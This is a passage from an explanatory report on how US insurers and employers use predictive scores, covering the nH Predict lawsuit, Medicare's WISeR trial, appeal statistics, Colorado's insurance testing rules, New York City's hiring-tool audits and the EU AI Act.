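The judge dismissed several state-law claims because federal Medicare law overrides them. He let two contract claims continue because UnitedHealthcare's plan documents told members that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would decide on insurance claims. The lawsuit is therefore about whether the company kept that promise, and a competitor that never made it might not face the same claim.

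The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026), issued on 9 March, requires the company to hand over documents on how nH Predict works, what it was meant to achieve, and how the company evaluated and paid the staff who recommend care. The magistrate judge did not require the company to disclose the tool's data, rules or source code, which she considered irrelevant to the contract claims. The plaintiffs can therefore look for evidence that staff had to follow the forecasts, but can't test whether the forecasts are accurate. The order also stated that the Senate report had confirmed a doubling of denials after UnitedHealthcare began using nH Predict in 2019, but the report found only that the two trends overlapped.

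The case is still far from a verdict. The plaintiffs want damages for everyone who paid premiums for human review and allegedly didn't get it. In August 2026, UnitedHealth asked to add a defence under the filed-rate doctrine, which limits lawsuits over prices that a regulator has approved. The plaintiffs objected in *Plaintiffs’ Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants’ Motion* (2026) that the company had known about their theory for years. Their experts had until 14 September to submit evidence for a class action, under the court's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026). The court has yet to decide whether nH Predict determines coverage.

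### The duty to consider the individual patient

Since January 2024, a federal rule has allowed Medicare Advantage insurers to deny care in a nursing facility only if the patient doesn't meet traditional Medicare's criteria for that setting. Insurers may use their own criteria only where Medicare's are not fully established. A doctor or another suitably qualified professional must review any denial made on medical grounds.

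The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency that runs Medicare, explained in February 2024 how this applies to software. An insurer may use a tool to help predict the length of a stay, but it must base its decision on the individual patient's circumstances and can't end care because of a prediction alone. In the example, the patient who needs 30 days is still covered on day 18 if she meets the criteria that day, however quickly the other nine recovered.

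The rule directly addresses the error of treating an average as an individual's need. But the criteria leave much to judgement, such as whether a patient still needs skilled care every day. A reviewer may judge the patient's condition differently after seeing a forecast of 16.6 days. The Senate staff criticised CMS for not saying how insurers should prevent this. In the SCHUFA case, by contrast, the EU Court of Justice asked how strongly a decision draws on a score. The Section 1557 rule on decision support tools also applies to these insurers, but it concerns discrimination.

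California passed a similar law in 2024, SB 1120, which has applied since January 2025. Software that insurers use to judge medical necessity must consider the person's own medical history and may not rely only on group data. Only a licensed doctor or another qualified health professional may deny, delay or change care on grounds of medical necessity, and state regulators may inspect the software. Arizona, Maryland, Nebraska and Texas passed related laws in 2025. Crowell & Moring's *WISeR Under Scrutiny* (2026), a note to the law firm's clients, describes growing pressure on health plans to show that software complements human judgement.

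These laws would not have helped the Minnesota plaintiffs. Federal law overrides state regulation of Medicare Advantage plans, except for rules on licensing and solvency, so SB 1120 mainly protects people with other kinds of insurance that the state regulates.

### Do reviewers overrule the computer?

Requiring human review is only useful if reviewers sometimes disagree with the software. The insurer Cigna is the best-known example of review as a formality. ProPublica reported in 2023 that a Cigna system compared claims with a list of accepted diagnoses for each test or treatment and passed the mismatches to doctors, who could reject them in batches. Over two months in 2022, the doctors denied more than 300,000 claims, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna replied that the system speeds up payment for common, fairly cheap procedures and that patients have already been treated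 by then. Because a doctor formally made each decision, this process would satisfy a law that only required a doctor to be involved.

People making other kinds of decisions also tend to follow a computer's suggestions. Polish job centres once used a score to sort unemployed people into groups that received different kinds of help. Clerks could change the computer's choice but did so in only about 0.6% of cases, according to the digital rights group Panoptykon. That low rate might mean that the score was usually right. Dratsch and colleagues avoided this ambiguity in a 2023 experiment by giving 27 radiologists suggestions for grading mammograms, some deliberately wrong. The most experienced radiologists graded 82% of the images correctly when the suggestion was right and only about 45% when it was wrong. Among the least experienced, accuracy fell from about 80% to 20%.

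The Texas results from Medicare's own trial of AI-assisted approval, which began in 2026, are more encouraging. According to PYMNTS's *Medicare Tests AI Prior Authorization in Six States*, 62% of requests were approved on first submission, and physicians' review raised the total to 84%. Physicians therefore approved 22 of every 38 requests (58%) that the first step didn't approve.

So reviewers don't always follow the software. Cigna's system and the Texas system both approved easy cases and passed the rest to doctors, so this design alone can't explain the difference. Time per case and the reviewers' incentives probably matter more. Neither the federal rule nor SB 1120 sets a minimum review time or forbids managers from rewarding staff for matching a forecast.

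### Denials that nobody appeals

Appeals are meant to catch reviewers' mistakes. *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials*, a report by the inspector general of the federal health department (HHS OIG), examined requests from June 2024, six months after the federal rule took effect, at 19 companies with 86% of all Medicare Advantage members. The insurers denied 12% of requests for admission to a skilled nursing facility. Patients or their providers appealed 18% of these denials, and the insurers reversed 95% of the denials that were appealed. They reversed 97% of appealed denials by naviHealth, which handled half of all the requests.

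An appeal may include records missing from the first request, so a reversal doesn't prove that the first reviewer was careless. But missing records alone can't easily explain a 95% reversal rate. The rate was lower for inpatient rehabilitation (43%) and long-term acute care hospitals (36%), according to a companion report, HHS OIG's *The Three Largest Medicare Advantage Organizations Denied Requests for Long-Term Acute Care*.

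The number of wrongful denials that go uncorrected depends on the cases nobody appeals. Suppose an insurer denies 1,000 requests. In the first scenario below, patients appeal 1% of the denials and win 80% of the appeals, so the insurer corrects 8 decisions. The second scenario uses the inspector general's rates for skilled nursing, which give 171 corrections.

| Share of unappealed denials that are wrong | 1% appeal, 80% win: wrong denials left | Share of wrong denials corrected | 18% appeal, 95% win: wrong denials left | Share of wrong denials corrected |
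|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same as among appeals (80% or 95%) | 792 | 1% | 779 | 18% |
| 40% | 396 | 2% | 328 | 34% |
| 13% | 129 | 6% | 107 | 62% |

The first row is probably too pessimistic, because people with strong cases are more likely to appeal. The 13% comes from an earlier study, in which the inspector general's office had a sample of 2019 denials checked against Medicare's rules, whether or not anyone had appealed. That figure covers all kinds of care. The office listed stays in facilities after hospital among the areas where wrongful denials were most likely, so the true share for nursing facilities may be higher. With 1% of denials appealed, appeals correct very few errors even in the last row. In 2022, patients contested fewer than 10% of all denied requests in Medicare Advantage.

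Appeals are also a weak deterrent. If an insurer wrongly denies 100 nursing stays and 18% of the patients appeal with a 95% success rate, it pays for about 17 stays and avoids 83. At traditional Medicare's average prices, it saves more than $1 million if those 83 patients get a month of care at home instead. The Senate subcommittee found that a UnitedHealthcare working group had discussed in December 2022 how to use machine learning to identify cases likely to be appealed, with the stated aim of making the right decision earlier. An insurer that took extra care only with those cases would lower its reversal rate without helping patients who are unlikely to appeal.

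### Medicare's own trial

Traditional Medicare, which the government runs itself, has rarely required approval in advance. On 1 January 2026 CMS began a trial called WISeR in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington. In the trial, technology companies use AI to help review requests for more than a dozen procedures that CMS considers prone to waste or fraud, such as certain spinal injections. The trial is due to run until the end of 2031.

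CMS requires these companies, too, to have a clinician review every denial. But it pays them a share of the money Medicare saves, up to 20% according to the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group quoted in Fierce Healthcare's *Nonprofit Electronic Frontier Foundation sues CMS over AI prior authorization demonstration*. At that rate, a company could earn up to $1,000 by refusing a $5,000 procedure. It loses the payment if the patient wins an appeal, though few patients may appeal. EFF found in records it obtained by suing CMS that a low quality score reduces a company's pay by only 5–10%.

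The first months went badly. CMS sent letters confronting four of the six companies, according to Hanson's Newsweek article *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings*. The New Jersey contractor had 459 cases waiting for a decision letter, some for 23 days, although it was supposed to decide within three. The Arizona contractor had sent no decision letters by late February, and CMS questioned the pattern of denials at Virtix, the contractor in Washington State. The companies that replied mostly blamed a rushed start. EFF found that two contractors denied more than 20,000 requests in the first three months, and that Virtix denied more than it approved.

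These numbers don't show how many denials were wrong. Even the 84% approval rate in Texas is hard to compare with the 92% that critics cite for Medicare Advantage, because WISeR covers only procedures that CMS already suspected were overused. The clearest evidence of harm is delay. In an April survey of 16 hospitals in Washington State, approval alone was taking four to eight weeks for procedures that patients used to get within about two weeks.

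It is also unclear how much the AI does. Think Global Health's *AI-Driven Pilot Program Delays Access to Care for Americans* quotes an anonymous engineer who says that CMS employees make the final decisions and that the software resembles text-analysis tools insurers have used for decades. If so, Texas's figures may be weak evidence of how people review AI recommendations. CMS has since introduced an exemption from the reviews for providers with at least ten requests and an approval rate of at least 90%, starting in Washington State in July (National Law Review's *Willy Wonka and WISeR* (2026)).

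Congress may end the trial before better data arrive. In July the Senate voted 50 to 46 against taking up a resolution to repeal it. A House committee had approved a ban on funding the trial, but the bill stalled. The temporary spending law that keeps WISeR running expires on 11 December 2026, so opponents can try again to stop the trial in the next spending bill.

### What a log of forecasts would add

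Regulators lack basic figures on Medicare Advantage denials. CMS has collected totals for all kinds of care combined, which can hide large changes in one kind. UnitedHealthcare's denial rate for nursing facilities rose ninefold while its overall rate hardly changed. The Senate staff wanted figures for each type of care and disclosure of how insurers use predictive software. In early 2024, CMS had declined to make insurers report which AI tools they used in a decision, because it thought the benefit did not justify the effort. In June 2026, the inspector general recommended collecting data on each request, including which contractor handled it. CMS neither accepted nor rejected the report's other three recommendations, which included finding out why so many denials are overturned on appeal.

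Even data on each request would not settle the dispute over nH Predict, because they would not include the forecast. A rule could require insurers to log, for every nursing stay, the predicted number of days, when the reviewer saw the prediction, the end date the reviewer chose, and the outcome of any appeal. In the example of ten patients, only three needed a stay within two days of the forecast. If an insurer's end dates fell that close for eight patients in ten, reviewers would probably be following the forecast. If the end dates differed from the forecast as widely as patients' needs did, UnitedHealth's description of the tool as a guide would be more convincing.

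CMS could not tell from a log whether patients were ready to leave, so it would also need to know which patients soon returned to hospital and whether the unappealed denials were right. If independent doctors reviewed a random sample of 400 unappealed denials, they could estimate the share that were wrong to within about five percentage points, which would be enough to distinguish the rows of the table above.

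## Colorado's insurers and New York's employers: testing required by law

Outsiders still can't tell whether nH Predict cut patients' care short, partly because no rule makes insurers keep the figures that would show it. A Colorado law requires insurers to check their scores for unequal results, and a New York City law requires the same of employers that use software to choose among job applicants. Hiring tools seldom use financial or health records, but New York's testing requirement is already in force and researchers have studied it closely, so it is the best evidence of what companies do when the law requires them to test.

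### Outside data in Colorado

Life insurers have long asked applicants about their health, family history and smoking. Many now also use information that applicants never gave them. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 21-169* (2021) calls this "external consumer data" and lists examples such as credit scores, shopping habits, home ownership, education, social media habits and court records. The law covers these sources and any model that uses them, at every stage from marketing to claims.

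Insurers may not use such data or models to discriminate unfairly by race or colour, ethnic or national origin, religion, disability, sex, sexual orientation, or gender identity and expression. Even unintentional discrimination counts if the data correlate with one of these characteristics, using them leads to a disproportionately bad outcome for the group, and that outcome "exceeds the reasonable correlation" to the insurance practice, including losses and costs. An insurer can defend a gap in prices by showing a similar gap in claims. Upstart's monitor looked for a less discriminatory alternative, but insurers do not have to.

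Life insurers do not have to test medical or family history that bears directly on how long someone is likely to live, unless they feed it into a model that also uses outside data. The law left the method of testing to the state's insurance commissioner, who had to consult insurers and consumer groups separately for each type of insurance. Testing rules could not take effect before January 2023.

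### Inventories and signed statements

The Colorado Division of Insurance began with life insurance in February 2022 and split the work into one regulation on management and another on testing. The management rule took effect for life insurers on 14 November 2023. The division's *Amended Regulation 10-1-1* (2025) extended it to insurers of private cars and to health plans from 15 October 2025.

Insurers must keep an inventory of every outside source and model they use, with its version and purpose. They must also monitor whether a model's performance drifts and document how they choose vendors. The board of directors or one of its committees oversees this work. An insurer that buys a score remains responsible for it and must produce any documents the division asks for, though the vendor may send them directly. A hospital that bought the cost score, by contrast, only had to make reasonable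 efforts to ask about it.

If a model that uses outside data informs a health plan's decision to refuse or change care, the rule also requires a care provider acting for the insurer to be ultimately responsible for that decision. But patients' medical records don't count as outside data, so the rule would not cover a forecast built only on those records.

Each insurer that uses outside data sends the division an annual report of at most ten pages, in which an officer attests that the insurer complies. An insurer that can't attest to compliance must submit a plan to correct the problem. Insurers that use no outside data submit a yearly statement saying so, signed by an officer. The regulation is narrower than the statute in that it requires insurers to look for unfair discrimination only by race.

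### The proposed test, worked through

The division published a draft of the testing rule for life insurers on 28 September 2023. Under the Colorado Division of Insurance's *Draft Proposed New Regulation 10-2-xx*, insurers would estimate each applicant's race or ethnicity from their first name, surname and address, much as testers of US lenders do. They would then compare Black, Hispanic, and Asian and Pacific Islander applicants with white applicants in two respects:

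| | Approvals | Premiums |
|---|---|---|
| Is the gap statistically significant? | p-value below 0.05 | p-value below 0.05 |
| Is it large enough to matter? | 5 percentage points or more | 5% or more above the average premium |

The comparison may control for age, sex, tobacco use, and the type and size of the policy, but not for credit scores or other outside data. It would therefore still show a gap that those data caused, whereas the regression in the Apple Card investigation could hide one.

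Suppose an insurer has sold the same policy to 4,000 white and 1,000 Black nonsmokers, and the two groups have the same mix of ages and sexes. It charges $2.00 a year for each $1,000 of coverage, or $2.50 if the customer has a low credit score.

| | White | Black | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers | 4,000 | 1,000 | 5,000 |
| With a low credit score | 800 | 500 | 1,300 |
| Average premium per $1,000 | $2.10 | $2.25 | $2.13 |

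With 5,000 customers, a gap of 15 cents is far too large to be due to chance. Black customers also pay 5.6% more than the average for all policies, so the insurer has to test its variables. However, whether the difference exceeds the 5% threshold depends on the mix of customers. If the insurer had 4,000 customers in each group and charged the same prices, the overall average would rise to about $2.18, and Black customers would pay only 3.4% more than that. The insurer would then not have to test its variables.

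To find out which variable is responsible, the insurer regresses premiums on every input, first without race and then with it. If the weight of an outside variable changes between the two regressions, the variable and the model count as unfairly discriminatory under the draft, and the insurer must fix the problem.

In the example, a low credit score adds 50 cents in the first regression. It also adds 50 cents in the second, where race has a weight of zero, because the insurer does calculate premiums this way. The credit score would pass the test, although it is the only cause of the gap. With a more complicated model, the regressions would only approximate the premiums, and adding race would nearly always change the weights a little, say from 50 cents to 49. The draft sets no minimum, so a variable would fail the test over a change of one cent.

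The draft also omits claims, which are central to the statute. The insurer could justify the gap if claims for the Black customers cost about 15 cents more per $1,000 than claims for the white customers, but probably not if they cost only 3 cents more. Fitting the two regressions to claims instead of premiums would be more useful, because it would show how much of the credit scores' ability to predict deaths comes from standing in for race.

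The American Academy of Actuaries supported the draft's aim but suggested changes, the first of which concerned its use of estimated race. The life insurers' trade association offered its own draft test in June 2024, according to *Colorado Division of Insurance Adopts Amended AI Governance Regulation* (Alvarez, Baysinger and colleagues, 2025). For car insurance, the division had not yet drafted a test in April 2025 and was still consulting on what data to request from insurers.

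### Reports without test results

The division has not adopted any of these tests. Its management rule requires insurers to describe the testing in their annual reports, so it had to waive that requirement. The Colorado Division of Insurance's *Revised Bulletin No. B-10.004* (2025) excused life insurers for 2024 and 2025 only, and the division expected test descriptions after that. The version of 10 June 2026 removed the deadline and extended the waiver to car and health insurers, according to ResourcePro's *Colorado Amended Bulletin B-10.004*. The waiver now lasts for each type of insurance until the division adopts a test for it.

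Life insurers have therefore been filing reports since 2024, and car and health insurers since 2025, about how they manage their models. The public can't read them, because the 2021 statute treats everything insurers submit as trade secrets and shields it from open-records requests, subpoenas and use in private lawsuits. The commissioner may publish combined figures, but there seems to be no public count of how many insurers use outside data or how many needed a plan to correct problems. The division had to tell legislators each year about any changes in insurance rates that resulted from the law's ban, but that duty expired on 1 July 2025.

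No insurer seems to have announced that it changed a model because of the law, though some may have done so quietly, for instance by dropping an outside data source to avoid the paperwork. Five years after the law passed, an insurer can still comply without calculating whether Black customers pay more than white ones.

### New York's audits of hiring tools

New York City's Local Law 144, by contrast, requires employers to publish a summary of their test results on their websites. Since July 2023, an employer that uses an automated tool to help decide whom to hire or promote must have an independent auditor check the tool every year for unequal results by sex, race and ethnicity. The employer must also tell candidates about the tool.

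The auditor calculates the same kind of impact ratio as in the Upstart tests, comparing each group with the one the tool selects most often. Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio, not even the 0.80 that US regulators use as a rule of thumb in hiring. An employer may keep using a tool with a ratio of 0.30 if it posts the figure, although other job discrimination laws still apply.

In a study reported in *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 Cornell University students looked for these audits in late 2023. They checked the websites of 391 employers, spending up to 30 minutes on each, as a determined job seeker might. They found audits from only 18 employers and notices from 13. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York at the time, 14 had posted an audit.

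The other employers didn't necessarily break the law. Some may not use such tools, and a few may have posted an audit where the students didn't find it. The researchers call this situation "null compliance", meaning that outsiders can count the employers that comply but can't tell which of the others were required to.

### Deciding that the law doesn't apply

This uncertainty comes mainly from the definition of a covered tool. The city's rules cover a score only if the employer relies on it alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including a person's. Suppose two employers use the same software to score applicants, and both give the score a weight of 40%. One gives the remaining 60% to an interview, so the score is not the heaviest criterion and the law doesn't apply. The other gives 30% each to an interview and a written test, so it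 has to pay for an audit.

Each employer decides for itself whether the law covers its tool, and nobody checks. It doesn't have to tell the city that it has a tool, or why it considers the tool exempt. Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' questions, 23 said the law did not apply to them. A lawyer quoted by Law360 described this as opting out by "deciding that the law doesn't apply to you". One company had posted an audit with a disclaimer that its tool was not covered.

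Employers also have a financial reason to decide this way. Fines run from $500 to $1,500 a day for each violation, or at most $547,500 a year for a single continuing violation. A published ratio of 0.60 could help rejected applicants win a discrimination suit that costs the employer much more. Auditors told researchers that some clients had paid for an audit and then chosen not to post it.

Selective publication probably explains why the published results looked so good. Only 9 of the 386 impact ratios in the Cornell study were below 0.80, but auditors said in interviews that many tools on the market, perhaps most, fall below that line. If employers post good results and withhold bad ones, the published audits give a false picture of the market even if each one is accurate.

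### What the published audits measure

Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, studied all 116 audits they could find up to November 2024. The results are less favourable in this larger collection, where 53% of the audits included at least one ratio below 0.80. The study also found problems that would remain even if every employer complied.

One problem is missing data. Applicants can decline to give their race or sex, and 83% of the audits lacked this information for some applicants. Suppose an audit covers 400 white applicants, of whom the tool selected 200, and 100 Black applicants, of whom it selected 45. The ratio of the selection rates is 0.45 / 0.50 = 0.90. Another 50 applicants didn't state their race. If all 50 were Black and the tool rejected them all, the true ratio would be 45/150 divided by 0.50, or 0.60. If it selected them all, the ratio would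 be about 1.27. Gerchick and colleagues calculated such limits for the real audits and found that 70% of the ratios could be below 0.80. They acknowledge that the missing applicants are unlikely to all belong to one group, and with a more realistic assumption the figure falls to 28%.

The audits may also not reflect how the employer uses the tool. For software that gives scores, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median. If 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply and 500 of each score above the median, the shares are equal and the ratio is 1.0. But if the employer interviews only the top 100 applicants, and 80 of them are men, a woman's chance of an interview is a quarter of a man's.

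Employers may also rely on data that the vendor has pooled from several companies, so an audit can include little or no data from the employer that posts it. When there was too little real data, auditors could use invented test data. In some cases, they assigned applicants random scores, which by design contain no information about the tool.

Enforcement has been weak too. In December 2025 the New York state comptroller published an audit of how the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforced the law over its first two years. The department had checked 32 companies and found one problem. The comptroller's staff checked the same companies and found at least 17 potential problems, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The department relied on complaints, but 75% of the auditors' test calls to the city's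 hotline never reached the department. Applicants are also unlikely to complain about a tool if nobody has told them it exists. The department has since agreed to most of the comptroller's recommendations, including interviewing companies and watching demonstrations of their tools where appropriate. Interviews and demonstrations would help it examine companies that claim to be exempt, if it chooses to visit them.

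### The EU's AI Act

The EU's Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024 takes a third approach, regulating how companies build a score as well as what it does. Its list of high-risk uses includes AI systems that assess people's creditworthiness or set their credit score, except those that detect fraud. It also includes systems that assess risks and set prices for individuals in life and health insurance, but not in car insurance.

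Most of the duties fall on the company that develops the system. It must manage risks, keep technical documentation and logs, and design the system so that people can oversee it. The company must also use relevant and representative training data and check them for biases that could lead to illegal discrimination. If other data are not sufficient for this check, it may process sensitive data such as ethnic origin under strict safeguards. European testers might therefore not need to infer ethnic origin from names and addresses, but few lenders hold such data.

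Developers of credit and insurance systems check their own compliance, with no outside auditor. Regulators can demand the documentation and the training and test data, and the source code if these are not enough. Before first use, lenders and insurers must also assess how the system could affect people's fundamental rights and send the results to the regulator. A company that breaks these duties can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. But the Act sets no maximum gap between groups, so a regulator would have to argue from the company's own records that the company handled a bias inadequately.

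The Act also gives people a right to an explanation from the bank or insurer that makes a decision, if the decision seriously affects them. The bank or insurer must explain the part the system played and the main elements of the decision. Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, this right applies even if the decision isn't fully automated and the score isn't decisive. However, the duty falls on the bank, not the credit bureau, so the bank may again have to explain a score whose formula it doesn't know. The developer must give the bank enough information to interpret the score, but this may be much less than SCHUFA itself must now explain.

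Companies have less freedom to declare themselves exempt under the EU's AI Act than New York's employers do under their law. The Act lets developers argue that a system on its high-risk list poses no significant risk, but not if the system profiles people, as credit scores do. A developer can still argue that its score isn't AI. Guidelines that the European Commission published in February 2025 include linear and logistic regression among the established methods that can fall outside the Act's definition of AI. Many traditional scorecards use logistic regression, so some of the most influential scores in Europe might escape the Act. The guidelines don't bind the courts, though, and a judge might find it odd that the Act names credit scoring but excludes the usual method.

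These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed a delay because the technical standards companies need were late and some countries had not yet appointed their regulators. In 2026 Parliament and the member states agreed to move the date to 2 December 2027 for the uses on the list and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices and machinery.

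The delay could have a lasting effect because the Act covers systems already in private use on the starting date only if their developers later change the design significantly. SCHUFA introduced its new score in March 2026. If the score counts as AI and keeps its present design, the high-risk duties may never apply to it. Section 37a may require SCHUFA to drop the points for time spent at an address, and doing so after the starting date could count as a significant change.

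### Colorado's wider law and the federal challenge

Colorado also tried to extend testing well beyond insurance. SB 24-205, which the governor signed with reservations in May 2024, covered AI used in important decisions about jobs, credit, housing, health care and other necessities. Companies would have had to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination, run risk-management programmes and assess each system's impact every year. The legislature twice failed to agree on amendments in 2025 and only delayed the law's start from February to 30 June 2026.

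The law never took effect. Elon Musk's company xAI challenged it in federal court as unconstitutional, the Justice Department joined the case, and the court stayed enforcement in April 2026, according to Illinois Lawyer Now's *The Colorado AI Act Everyone Was Preparing for No Longer Exists* (2026). On 14 May the governor signed a replacement, SB 26-189, due to take effect on 1 January 2027. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026), xAI's case could still delay the new law.

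The new law drops the impact assessments and the duty of care but requires notices and explanations for the people affected. Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) compares these requirements to those of the Fair Credit Reporting Act. The law applies when a tool "materially influences" a decision. Unless the attorney general's rules define this phrase tightly, companies will be able to avoid the law by arguing that their tools fall outside it, much as New York's employers do. Only the attorney general can enforce the law, with penalties of up to $20,000 per violation, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework*.

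The court case was part of a wider federal campaign against state AI laws. In 2025 Congress considered a ten-year ban on enforcing them, but the Senate removed it from a budget bill by 99 votes to 1. That December President Trump signed an executive order that told the Justice Department to set up a task force to sue states over such laws, and it criticized Colorado's by name. An executive order can't cancel a state law; that takes an act of Congress or a court ruling. Colorado's law had already faced two years of industry pressure and the governor's own doubts, so the lawsuit probably hastened the repeal more than it caused it.

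The insurance law, SB 21-169, is better protected. Under the McCarran-Ferguson Act of 1945, a federal statute does not override a state's insurance regulation unless the statute specifically concerns insurance. A general federal ban on state AI laws would therefore probably not override Colorado's insurance rules, although an insurer could still challenge them under the Constitution.

### Who tests, and what happens next

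| | Colorado insurers | New York employers | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who tests? | The insurer, by the state's method | An independent auditor the employer pays | The developer |
| Who sees the result? | The regulator, in confidence | Anyone who finds it online | The regulator, on request |
| What counts as failing? | Under the draft, a large gap that the test links to outside data | Nothing | No fixed number |
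| What follows? | The insurer must fix the model | Nothing, if the employer posts the result | Correction or withdrawal, possible fines |
| Who decides whether the duty applies? | The insurer, in a signed yearly statement | The employer, without telling anyone | The developer, but any score that profiles people and counts as AI is covered |
| Does testing apply now? | No | Yes | From 2 December 2027 |

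New York requires employers to publish their audit results but sets no pass mark, which seems to be the worst combination for getting honest results. Posting a bad ratio exposes an employer to lawsuits, while keeping the audit private carries little risk because the city rarely checks. Colorado's insurers can report a problem without handing evidence to private plaintiffs, so they have less reason to avoid finding one. However, the public has to trust the division to act on what it learns. The division could reduce the need for that trust by publishing combined figures, as the statute allows, such as how many insurers had a gap above the threshold and how many changed a model.

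New York could adopt Colorado's signed statement at little cost. The Cornell students found no audit at 373 of the 391 employers and could conclude nothing about them. If an officer of each company had to declare every year whether it uses a covered tool, the city could pick 50 companies at random from those that said no and check how they hire. A false statement would be much easier to punish than a failure to post an audit.
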